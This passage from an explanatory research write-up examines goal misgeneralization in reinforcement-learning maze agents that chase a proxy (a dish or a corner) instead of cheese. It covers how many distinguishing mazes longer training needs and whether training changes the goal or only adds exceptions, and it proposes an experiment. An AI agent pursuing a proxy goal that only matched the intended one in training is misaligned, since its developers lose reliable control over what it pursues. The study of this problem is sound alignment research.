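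Longer training helped most clearly when 0.1% of the training mazes were distinguishing. In that case, agents trained with domain randomization still pursued the dish after 200 million steps but gradually stopped as training continued. Longer training helped less when the share was smaller, and even after 1.5 billion steps the agents were less robust than those that most regret-based methods had produced in 200 million. The researchers describe the overall effect of longer training as slight.

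The settings make it possible to estimate how many distinguishing mazes each agent met.

| Share of distinguishing mazes | Met in 200 million steps | Met in 1.5 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16,000 | 117,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,600 | 12,000 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 1,200 |
| 0.001% | 16 | 120 |

When distinguishing mazes made up 1% of training, 200 million steps were enough to prevent the proxy, and a 0.1% share took several times as long. This roughly fits the idea that the agent needs several thousand distinguishing mazes, however quickly they come. If it needed 12,000, a 0.01% share would require about 15 billion steps and a 0.001% share about 150 billion. At the reported speed of 40 minutes per 200 million steps, those runs would take about 50 hours and three weeks, respectively. That is practical for a mouse in a small maze, but the diminishing returns suggest that the runs would take longer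 than this estimate.

Two features of the experiment made it easier for longer training to remove the proxy. The generator supplied distinguishing mazes at a constant rate whatever the agent had learned, so the agent could not avoid them. The learning rate also stayed constant, whereas many training runs reduce it over time, so later experience changes the policy less. The experiment therefore tests whether repeated exposure to distinguishing mazes changes the policy, but it can't show what happens when the agent's own habits make those mazes rarer. The extra copies of the dish's position, by contrast, favoured the proxy by making it unusually attractive.

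### Whether the goal changes or only gains an exception

An agent that has learned to collect cheese in the mazes it keeps meeting may now be seeking cheese, or it may still be heading for the dish except in mazes of that kind. The two policies can earn the same reward throughout training and then differ in another kind of maze. If longer training works by adding exceptions, it has to add one for every kind of situation that matters.

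Some results look more like exceptions to the proxy. For the task in which cheese usually lies in the corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built 122 mazes that differed only in the position of the cheese. Agents that had trained with more distinguishing mazes, or with better methods, found the cheese in more of these positions. The change was not all-or-nothing, and several agents still failed at some positions. Each set of results comes from a single training run, and some positions are harder to reach than others, so exceptions may not be the only reason the results are uneven.

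In another experiment, the distinguishing mazes always had the cheese within a limited region around the corner, and the agents were then tested with the cheese anywhere. Regret-based methods trained agents more on these mazes and in some cases prevented the proxy goal even when the cheese was outside the region, so what an agent learns from a narrow set of contradictions can generalize well beyond it. Agents trained with domain randomization did badly whatever the size of the region, so they may have failed because the distinguishing mazes were rare, not because the region was small. The earlier cheese experiment by Langosco and colleagues is less ambiguous, because their agents met contradictions constantly and still relied on location unless the region was large.

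The longer runs in the dish task provide some evidence of a broader change, because the test mazes were new and the agents had not simply memorized what to do in particular layouts. But the same generator produced the distinguishing mazes for training and testing. If an agent passes all 256 tests, its failure rate on mazes from that generator is probably below about 1.2%, but the tests don't show how it would behave in a maze with two dishes or no dish.

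Even after an agent learns to handle situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, it may lose that ability once it stops visiting them, as PPO agents did on the forced detours in the T-Maze.

Byrnes argues that when an agent locks in some of its desires early, the ones it keeps depend on what it happened to learn first. This may vary with the training environment, the network's built-in biases and even the random seed. Partial correction could vary in the same way, so two agents with identical training scores might have different exceptions.

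No published experiment appears to test the last step of the argument directly. Such an experiment would start with an agent that has an established proxy goal and train it further until its own experience had corrected its behaviour in one kind of distinguishing situation. Researchers would then test it in another kind that it had never met in training, such as mazes with several dishes, and compare it with an agent that had met distinguishing situations from the start. Repeating the tests as training continued would show whether the proxy disappears in all situations at about the same time or only in those the agent has experienced.
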